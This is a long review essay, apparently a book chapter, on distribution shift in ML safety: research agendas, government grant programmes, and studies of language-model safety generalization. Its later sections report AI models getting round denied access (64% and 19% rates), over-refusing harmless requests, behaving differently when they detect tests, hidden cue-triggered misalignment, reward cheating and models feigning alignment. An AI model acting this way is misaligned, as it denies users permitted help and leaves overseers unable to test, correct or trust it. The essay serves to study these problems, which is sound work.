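The argument that industry incentives will make systems reliable is weaker for rare and extreme events. Companies learn from failures that happen often enough to measure, but a failure that occurs once in a million uses may never appear in testing. A company also cannot lose more than it has, so it has little extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it. Critch accepted a version of this point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he thought existential risk was most likely to come from competition among AI systems and their owners, in circumstances that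 industry incentives do not naturally cover.

Hidden goal failures are another gap. Companies would quickly fix a delivery robot that went to the wrong address, but they have much less reason to look for a wrong goal in a system that has behaved well in every test and every sale so far.

Critch thought researchers had somewhat neglected robustness in reinforcement learning, the method behind the coin agent, and that this had improved by 2020, partly because of growing interest in AI safety. Some researchers valued the mainstream topics more highly than Critch did. In a later post, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author presented many of the areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as ways to reduce existential risk.

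A funder persuaded by these answers would still have little reason to pay for a better pneumonia classifier. Better candidates would be methods for estimating the chance of very rare failures and the study that Shah and colleagues wanted next. That study would vary the features that stay fixed in training, one at a time, and count how often a system has learned the wrong goal.

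## Research roadmaps and grant programmes for mainstream researchers, 2021–2026

Studying very rare failures and wrongly learned goals takes ordinary machine learning skills, and far more people had those skills than were working on alignment. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt to recruit some of these people. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written "Concrete Problems". The paper presents four areas as ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which means protecting AI systems from dangers around them, such as hackers.

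In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues explain the division using a wet floor. They define the risk from a hazard as

risk = how common the hazard is × how much people are exposed to it × how much harm it does

A fall on a wet floor does less harm to a young adult than to an elderly person, and this resilience corresponds to robustness. Monitoring corresponds to a warning sign that keeps people off the floor, and external safety corresponds to a fan that dries it sooner. Alignment corresponds to building a system that doesn't spill the water.

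The paper opens with AI in medical settings, on roads and in military command centres, where failures could kill people. It cites none of the studies of hospital failures that others had used to make a similar near-term case. For medical settings, it cites a network whose developers reported that it matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia. It mentions COVID-19, along with the 2008 financial crisis, as a rare event that groups of people handled badly, not as a cause of model failures. As an example of computers failing, Hendrycks and colleagues use the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes.

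### The robustness agenda

The first half of the robustness agenda is about rare events. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, and a driver should sometimes ignore one, for example when a traffic officer holds it upside down. As in Critch's calculation about a million operations, a test can easily miss rare cases that a large fleet of cars will meet every day. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that very large driving datasets had not solved this problem, and they expected future systems to work in more complicated places than roads.

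"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for benchmarks with more extreme shifts than existing ones such as WILDS, including events that would be difficult even for people. Researchers could simulate such events, or build environments where a sudden shock permanently changes what happens next or where a system's outputs change the data it later receives. The paper also called for models that keep adapting after release, and for defences against people who feed them bad data.

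The second half is about deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that too much research assumes an attacker who can make only tiny changes. Malware, for instance, only has to get past the detector, so it doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. They suggest testing defences against kinds of attack the defender has not seen, and using several cameras so that a system can detect when one image is inconsistent with the others.

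In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also respond to Critch's argument that companies would make their systems robust anyway. They agree that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but say companies have little reason to prepare for events outside their experience. They cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in a hurry to keep up with a competitor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. This is a good example of incentives failing, because aviation is heavily regulated and crashes are very expensive for manufacturers. It is weaker evidence for robustness research in particular, since Boeing's trouble was unsafe design choices and pressure on inspectors.

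Their case for starting early is less convincing. They cite an estimate that about 75% of the most critical decisions about a system's safety are made early in its development. The figure comes from a 1984 report on buying military aircraft, and a machine learning model is much easier to retrain than an aeroplane is to redesign.

### Competent errors and gamed objectives

Robustness and alignment overlap in two places in the paper. The first is a short passage on "competent errors", in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but carries out the wrong routine. For example, a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card might choose the wrong destination. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the first experiments by Langosco and colleagues, so this is goal misgeneralization under another name, and they treat it as a robustness problem. The second is the conclusion,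 where they repeat that even a system with a well-chosen objective might pursue the wrong goal after a rare event.

The connection is real, but it takes up one sentence of the research agenda, and the example is not very clear. An assistant that books the wrong city may have misheard the request, whereas the agent in the coin game reliably went to the wrong place for an identifiable reason.

The paper's other link between reliability work and alignment is probably stronger. Developers often cannot write down what they want an agent to do, so they train a second network to score its behaviour and then train the agent to get high scores. If the scoring network makes mistakes, the agent can raise its score by exploiting them, much as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier.

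An invented example shows why a low error rate is not enough. Suppose the scoring network is wrong about one action in 1,000, and that it gives those harmful actions its highest scores. An agent that picks an action at random will choose a harmful one 0.1% of the time. An agent that considers 1,000 independent candidates and takes the one with the highest score will choose a harmful one with probability

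1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 candidates the figure is above 99%. The scoring network has not changed, but the agent's search has shifted its choices towards actions that the network scores wrongly. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani made this argument about steering towards rare errors in 2016, and it gives alignment researchers a reason to care about robustness that doesn't depend on failures in hospitals or on roads.

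### Two explanations for two audiences

The published paper defines its subject as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". An appendix scores each problem partly by whether solving it would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes", and gives rare-event robustness two out of three for importance. But the paper never explicitly states that AI might cause human extinction.

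Hendrycks explained why in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research for people interested in alignment. The four had avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board) so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they had left existential risks implicit, hinted at them or used the phrase about permanent catastrophes. The comment then gave the connections that the paper had left out:

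| Problem | Example or use in the paper | Link to existential risk in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Cars misread unusual stop signs | A powerful system might start pursuing the wrong thing in a new situation |
| Attacks | Malware gets past a detector | An agent could exploit errors in a learned measure of what people want |
| Unusual inputs | Operators need warning of hazards and misuse | Detectors could help find engineered microbes and deceptive AI |
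| Hidden functions | A piece of jewellery makes a face-recognition system admit an intruder | A system might behave well until it is able to turn on people |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers damage power grids | Thieves could spread powerful models, perhaps a worse danger than the spread of nuclear weapons |

In a 2022 post in the series Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and a co-author gave the same reason for the paper's reticence, writing that much of its academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk. The lead author thus said publicly that the introduction was written with the audience's reaction in mind, a motive that is usually hard to infer from an introduction alone.

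The 2022 post covers many of the same problems from the standpoint of existential risk. It keeps a separate entry for robustness to attack but drops the one for robustness to rare events, the part of the 2021 agenda closest to distribution shift in hospitals, though its general remarks mention unusual events. The post also defines robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from outside the model, and alignment as reducing hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. By those definitions, a competent error would belong under alignment. Writing for readers who already worried about extinction, Hendrycks gave ordinary distribution shift less prominence and drew a sharper line between robustness and alignment.

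### Arguments for and against the indirect approach

In the newsletter comment, Hendrycks mainly argued that solving the paper's problems would take thousands of researchers, and that over a third of the machine learning community should work on safety. Research only about AGI would never attract that many, Hendrycks said, because most academics would not consider it, but they might respond to interesting problems and the prospect of prestige. Hendrycks also thought that if researchers would not deal with existing risks, they would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones, and told alignment researchers to stop sneering at people whose work was useful in both the short and the long term.

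A related argument is that the problems are worth solving whatever anyone believes about extinction, because a car that handles strange stop signs saves lives now. Hendrycks also argued for starting with simple cases because researchers still could not build a handwritten-digit classifier that was reliable on unusual inputs. He concluded that nobody should assume more capable systems will become reliable without special effort.

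The third argument is about precision, which "Concrete Problems" had also given as a reason to avoid extreme scenarios. But a paper can be precise and still discuss extinction. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discussed existential risk openly only a year after "Unsolved Problems", and its stated aim was to make the discussion more precise. "Unsolved Problems" therefore left extinction out mostly because of how its readers were expected to react.

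*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a case for candour about the risk. It uses a complaint about early press coverage of COVID-19: if the chance of a devastating pandemic was 10%, that should have been the headline. The post also says that machine learning researchers do not seem to be inactive about AGI because they are confident it will go well. If that is right, many are merely uncertain, and an argument about the size of the risk might move them. A paper that only hints at the risk cannot do that, and critics cannot examine or refute a claim it doesn't state.

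There is some evidence that by the mid-2020s plain language no longer put researchers off, at least when it came with funding. Open Philanthropy funded established academics, including Chelsea Finn at Stanford and Dan Klein at Berkeley, for work it openly called AI alignment. In July 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched a fund called the Alignment Project. It has awarded its first 60 grants, and total support has reached £27 million. Its announcement describes alignment research as building AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Neither example shows that Hendrycks was wrong about 2021, because chatbots had since made powerful AI a much more respectable subject. Researchers may also have accepted the grants without sharing the funders' reasons for offering them.

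The other objection is that a field can lose its original purpose as it grows. When some people tried to interest the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in AI safety in 2022, others who worried about AI risk argued against involving it. They expected government money to distort researchers' priorities and feared a great many papers that missed the point. Supporters replied that NSF grants would make the subject respectable and bring in many more capable people.

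Treating rare events as the link between the two concerns can encourage this drift. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, notes on teaching material that covers similar ground to the paper, says that existential risks are usually extreme cases of rare events, and concludes that models able to withstand such events are valuable. This reasoning works for a disaster that reaches a system from outside, such as a market crash or a new disease, but works badly for one that the system causes by competently pursuing the wrong goal. A researcher could spend a career on the first kind of problem, believing it to be a milder form of the second, and make little progress on the second.

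### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF announced a programme that provided a limited test of these predictions. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The LessWrong post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* reported that the programme followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential.

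NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years. NSF planned to award up to five grants of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million each year. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

The call for proposals explains the programme's purpose by saying that AI systems are growing, gaining new abilities and entering high-stakes settings, and it names healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. This explanation doesn't mention alignment, extinction or long-term risk. Parts of the call are so close to the wording of "Unsolved Problems" that the paper was very likely a source. For example, both criticise developers for evaluating models "pointwise", meaning one test case at a time, and both say that safety needs more than accuracy and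 scale.

NSF's list of behaviour that developers must prevent begins with wrong predictions and crashes, then adds "silent failures", such as a model being unjustifiably confident about unfamiliar data or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last example describes goal misgeneralization, so academics could apply for money to study it without having read about alignment or knowing that anyone connected the problem with human extinction.

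Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and give a way to measure how far the system met that standard. They also had to test the method in simulations, prototypes and actual systems. For the larger grants, NSF would return a proposal without review if it included no experiment on an actual system. NSF would count the programme as a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable places and support the explanation with rigorous evidence.

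This standard is demanding, but a guarantee that depends on listed conditions does not cover an unlisted one, such as a new disease. NSF recognised this and asked for better monitoring to deal with "unknown unknowns". It also suggested examining a model's internal logic for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Shah and colleagues had proposed this method, among others, for systems that hide a wrong goal.

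The NSF programme excluded work that made systems safer mainly by raising their accuracy on standard tasks. Miller and colleagues had found that improving ordinary accuracy often improves accuracy under distribution shift, so the rule limited funding to progress beyond what companies would achieve anyway. One reader of the LessWrong post thought the rule was weaker than it looked, because it still allowed research that gave insight into how models work but did more to make them powerful than to make them safe.

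NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers. Hendrycks had called that research necessary for stopping agents from gaming a learned objective, so the exclusion removed the part of robustness research with the best technical case for helping alignment. A project on gamed objectives might still have qualified if the applicants described the agent as pursuing an unintended objective rather than as an attacker.

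### What the first grants paid for

The first round was slightly larger than planned. NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each. Most are about robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world:

- Princeton would build a supervisor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary.
- The University of Virginia would search for rare but realistic situations in which driving software fails, then change the software so that the failure does not recur.
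- Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study distribution shift in electricity networks, a subject close to the imaginary power-grid accident in "Concrete Problems".
- The University of Wisconsin-Madison would develop methods for detecting data unlike the training data.

Although NSF's announcement listed healthcare first among high-stakes settings, none of the 11 project summaries mentions patients or hospitals. The medical failures, or at least the idea that AI was entering medicine, helped justify the programme, but the first grants went mainly to engineers of autonomous systems. NSF may have received few good medical proposals, and methods for detecting unfamiliar data could still be useful in hospitals.

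Two summaries come closer to alignment. Harvard's project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, would seek mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT do not stray from their intended behaviour. A project at UCLA and the University of Illinois would test whether programs that generate text or other sequences obey safety constraints, which, according to its summary, would help "align AI systems with human values". Most of the money went to reliability, as critics worried about a loss of purpose would have predicted. But supporters could point out that a government agency also paid for work that mentioned long-term safety and human values, under a call for proposals that mentioned neither.

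In public, NSF kept to the engineering explanation. Federal News Network reported that the programme would apply lessons from bridges and aeroplanes to software. Michael Littman, a senior NSF official, said the aim was software that is safe at release and stays safe as it adapts to new data.

### A defence programme on unfamiliar situations

The US military had its own reasons to want systems that cope with change. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON. Its manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of a chess game whose rules change halfway through, where software that has mastered ordinary chess might not notice that the board is larger or that the aim is now to capture all the pawns. Soldiers face comparable surprises when the weather changes or an enemy does something new.

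SAIL-ON divided its researchers into those who invented changes and those who built agents to handle them. The second group did not know in advance what would change, so they could not tailor their methods to it, as developers can with a fixed benchmark such as WILDS. An agent had to notice the change and adjust quickly, without a large new training set.

DARPA justified the programme by its military usefulness and did not mention alignment or long-term risk. In one respect, though, its chess example is closer to the coin game than the hospital failures are. A program that still plays expertly for checkmate after the aim of the game changes has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal. If the program could work out the new aim from its score, the remedy would also be the same as for goal misgeneralization. But the rules of chess define what counts as winning, whereas alignment researchers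 also have to worry about a system that could work out what people want and does something else.

### ARPA-H's programme for degrading clinical models

The failures in hospitals led more directly to PRECISE-AI (Performance and Reliability Evaluation for Continuous Modifications and Useability of Artificial Intelligence), a programme at ARPA-H, an American agency that funds ambitious health research. According to MedTech Dive, ARPA-H said that no clinical AI models are regularly tested while in use, and that nobody is required to update one that is performing below its best. Hospitals rely mainly on doctors' intuition to detect a model that has got worse, and ARPA-H warned that a model might cause misdiagnoses before anyone notices.

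Finlayson and colleagues had tried to improve that intuition by advising doctors on what to look for. ARPA-H considered doctors' intuition too unreliable and variable, and wanted software to replace it. It argued from the possibility of harm and gave no count of patients misdiagnosed in this way.

ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* divides the work among five groups. The first would gather data from across a hospital to establish each patient's true condition. The second would check a model's output against those findings, identify the cause of any decline, and either suggest a correction or make it automatically. The third would find better ways to tell doctors how uncertain a model's output is. The fourth would share data among hospitals, and the fifth would independently check the other groups' results.

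The first part may be the most important, because it could let a hospital measure a model's errors directly instead of watching for shifts in its predictions, as the Toronto researchers did. But someone still has to decide what counts as the truth. A monitoring system that took billing codes as the truth would have overstated how well Epic's first sepsis model performed.

Automatic correction can also make a model underestimate risk. If patients do well because the model prompted early treatment, the software may lower their predicted risk as though it had been too high, repeating the asthma mistake of the 1990s without anyone reviewing the change. A check by a separate team should help, provided that the team looks at how patients were treated as well as how they fared.

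ARPA-H wanted tools that would work in more than one place. Under its *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, teams choose two medical uses and test each at three clinical sites in the first phase, then add two more uses in the second. Teams submit three-year budgets covering both phases. ARPA-H expects to keep only some teams for a third phase, in which they must form groups able to combine the first three parts into one set of tools. JD Supra's *ARPA-H Announces New Funding* gave January 15, 2025 as the deadline for responses to the draft call.

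ARPA-H presented the programme as a way to keep medical tools working at their best. It did not appeal to alignment or long-term risk, and did not need to, because the risk of misdiagnosis is enough to justify the expense to a health agency.

### The FDA and models that change

Manufacturers of many medical devices must submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. This rule suits devices that stay the same for years, but it can discourage a company from retraining a model that is getting worse. It also makes tools for correcting medical models less useful, since the manufacturer may have to wait for permission each time.

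In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. Under the FDA's final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes and how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. This partly settles which parts of a model a developer may change after approval, which Subasri and colleagues considered unclear.

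For example, the maker of a pneumonia model might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals adopt a new kind of scanner. The plan could require testing the new version on images from that scanner at several hospitals, and releasing it only if it catches at least 90% of cases. A company can write such a plan because it knows that hospitals buy new scanners, but planning for a disease that nobody has seen is much harder.

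Approving changes in advance also does not settle how anyone will know that a change is needed. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which measurements and data sources people rely on, what should prompt a response, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The request did not oblige manufacturers or hospitals to monitor anything.

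Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a hospital wants to check that a model still catches 90% of cases of a disease that affects 2% of its patients. It needs about 5,000 patients to find 100 cases. If the model catches 90 of them, the true rate could easily be from 83% to 94%. A small hospital might wait months for a result that can't distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, and by then its patients may have changed again. Pooling results from many hospitals would be faster, but it could hide a failure at one of them.

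Like ARPA-H, the FDA was concerned with whether medical products are safe and effective, and its documents on changing and measuring models do not discuss alignment or long-term risk. Questions of safety and effectiveness may become harder to separate from alignment as the products change. ARPA-H has launched another programme, ADVOCATE, to develop AI that helps care for people with heart disease between appointments, partly because some American counties have no cardiologist. ARPA-H plans to involve the FDA throughout, so the agency can work out how to regulate AI that deals directly with patients. Accuracy alone would be a poor standard for such a system, because if its developers rewarded it for keeping people out of hospital, for instance, it might learn to talk them out of reporting chest pain.

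## Distribution shift in the safety training of language models, 2022–2026

The heart-care agent that ARPA-H wants to develop would have to talk with patients, who can say anything. A pneumonia model receives only chest X-rays, so its developers can at least list some of the ways another hospital's X-rays might differ. The inputs to general-purpose language models have no such limits. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began using these models for almost everything, although companies had trained them to behave well on a much smaller range of requests.

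How a model behaves on requests that its safety training did not cover depends on how that training generalizes. This made distribution shift a direct question for alignment, because the behaviour developers intended may fail to carry over to those requests, as may the model's accuracy.

### Safety training covers a sample of requests

A company first trains a language model to predict text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. It then fine-tunes the model, partly for safety, by training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewarding it for good answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI traditionally taught its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. This worked well for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the intent was unclear.

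Testing the model on more requests like those in its training data won't reveal the problem. The rate that matters is

failure rate in use = Σ (share of requests of kind *k*) × (failure rate on kind *k*)

Suppose a model complies with 0.1% of harmful requests in chat and 20% of harmful requests to operate software, and its safety data contain only chat. A test drawn from the same data will give a rate of 0.1%. If a tenth of the harmful requests in use involve software, the true rate is about 2.1%, about twenty times higher.

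*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found such a gap using 2,304 prompts and five models. A model's refusals in chat poorly predicted whether it would carry out an unsafe request through a software tool. In the worst cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the models, so its weakness cannot be the whole cause.

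*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models that control robots. Its evidence is weaker because each task had only one wording and a language model judged the simulated results.

One explanation is that safe behaviour is harder to generalize than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a teacher that did its tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably less well. What counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting old files may be the purpose of one task but do serious damage in another.

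Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. If a harmless phrase often accompanied harmful requests in training, the model may use it as a shortcut for deciding when to refuse, like the mark in the corner of an X-ray. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that the harmless examples developers add to prevent this are too unlike the phrases that trigger refusals. In one experiment with a general collection of harmless instructions, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 67%. The paper proposes writing harmless requests that contain the triggering phrases.

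OpenAI has since changed its safety training to assess the model's answer instead of the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues report that this made GPT-5 safer, especially on subjects such as biology, where the same knowledge can be used to help or harm. The newer training may also work better on requests with unfamiliar wording, since the wording doesn't change how dangerous a given answer is.

### Bad medical advice as training data

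Fine-tuning can also undo good behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

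Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and to give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

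Wang and colleagues produced the wrong health advice on purpose, and no clinic used the resulting models, so these experiments don't show medical AI failing in deployment. They are also artificial as tests of ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

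The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which small models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers were judged misaligned after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training, based on 1,344 answers from each of the three models.

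The choice of examples matters too. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, mild misalignment appeared with 25% wrong answers about health, but only with 75% wrong answers for code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared selections of 5% of the bad examples and found that one led to a misalignment rate of about 20% and another to as much as 60%.

Domingues and colleagues compared eight models under one procedure, using 13 training datasets and eight kinds of misbehaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

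Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, gives a score of 0.2. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. The fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why that model hardly changed. The Ministral model also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. Lost skill has long been hard to separate from a changed goal, and it may account for part of that model's score.

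### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features that people can try to interpret. One feature responded to toxic speech by morally questionable people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, although other features, including several related to sarcasm, had similar effects.

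On this account, emergent misalignment resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied. "Give bad advice about health" and "be a bad character" both fit the training examples, and they lead to different answers only on subjects other than health. Emergent misalignment differs slightly from goal misgeneralization, because the coin agent received correct rewards throughout training, whereas these models learned from wrong answers.

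In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general evil character. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The farther a prompt was from the data, the less the fine-tuned model misbehaved on it. The correlation between distance and misbehavior averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern.

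This reverses the pattern in the hospital failures, because here the training itself does the damage and an unfamiliar prompt is safer.

The correlation probably overstates how regular the effect is, because Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of prompts and chose the layer of each network that gave the best result. For the advice datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which could make misbehaviour easier. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

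In another strong piece of evidence, Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, and the effect shrank by 52.5% on average. They also tried to remove misalignment by suppressing a direction in a model's internal activity. For a model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but suppressing one taken from a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.28%. If all such models shared a single evil character, suppressing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers, so there may be several characters, each tied to particular data.

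### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

At first the effect seemed easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues gave about 120 examples of secure code to the model they had trained on insecure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment.

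In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such remedies can hide the problem. They trained models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful data, then asked the standard questions with and without a cue from the harmful data. In one experiment, only the fish recipes contained poison, and the cue was a reference to fishing or the sea. In another, the harmful data were insecure code, and the cue was an instruction to format the answer like code.

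| Training mixture | Model | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, added after the insecure code, did not fully remove the effect when the cue was present. Secure code might work better, because Wang and colleagues found that examples from the same subject as the original training did more to reverse it. But companies train on mixtures of data, so a few bad examples among many good ones could still produce a model that passes its tests but misbehaves in a narrow set of circumstances.

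In a related intervention, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, to make it less likely to behave that way elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way could also show misalignment when given instructions that resembled the training prompt, including some with the opposite meaning. This happened less often when the model was trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

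A single score can hide problems even without a special cue. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same score on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception.

### When a model recognises a test

A cue can also reveal that someone is testing the model. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real. Its developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, while users will see 10%. A larger test of the same kind will make the 2% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

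This shift between evaluation and deployment differs from the move to a new hospital. A new hospital's X-rays are different regardless of how the model interprets them, and the developer can test the model on some of them. A model that recognises tests may receive almost the same request in evaluation and deployment but act differently because of what it infers from small clues. Any method the developer uses to observe the model may supply such a clue, and a more capable model will probably detect more of them.

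The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues could also use clues about an X-ray's source, but those clues didn't show whether anyone was checking the network's answers. A model can recognise a test without any plan to deceive. If its safety training used scenarios that look like tests, it might have learned to behave best in such scenarios.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model often mentioned being in a test, and probably detected tests even when it did not mention them. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) found that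 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about its test environment. METR warned that further training might only make models better at evading monitors, and that outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to a company's systems.

Counting a model's comments about tests is an imperfect measure of its awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, such comments were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to Mythos Preview refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

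An obvious response is to make tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models do in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in 7. Across all categories, though, the method was no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

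The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, which the method predicted would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. It occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by changes in what users asked from errors caused by an imperfect simulation. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. For frequent misbehaviour over a few months, changes in what users asked therefore caused less error than the imperfect simulation did. Replaying ordinary conversations still leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved, because they rarely contain the extreme situations that Anthropic was trying to test.

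OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests the company built after training. In one, the model meets a barrier while working, such as a denied access request, and should not look for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one in 64% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI calls its results some evidence that good behaviour generalizes, but says they should be read alongside the remaining failures and the model's awareness of tests. It also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and warned that distribution shift between internal and external use limits what the simulation can predict about customers' use.

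### Plaut's case for caution

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is the broadest attempt to treat all of this as one problem. Plaut lists medical errors, car crashes, discrimination, cybercrime and rogue AI, and argues that distribution shift can cause all of them. Developers would presumably not release a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly afterwards, something has probably changed. This includes a model that pretends to be aligned, because it behaves well under supervision and badly once the supervision stops.

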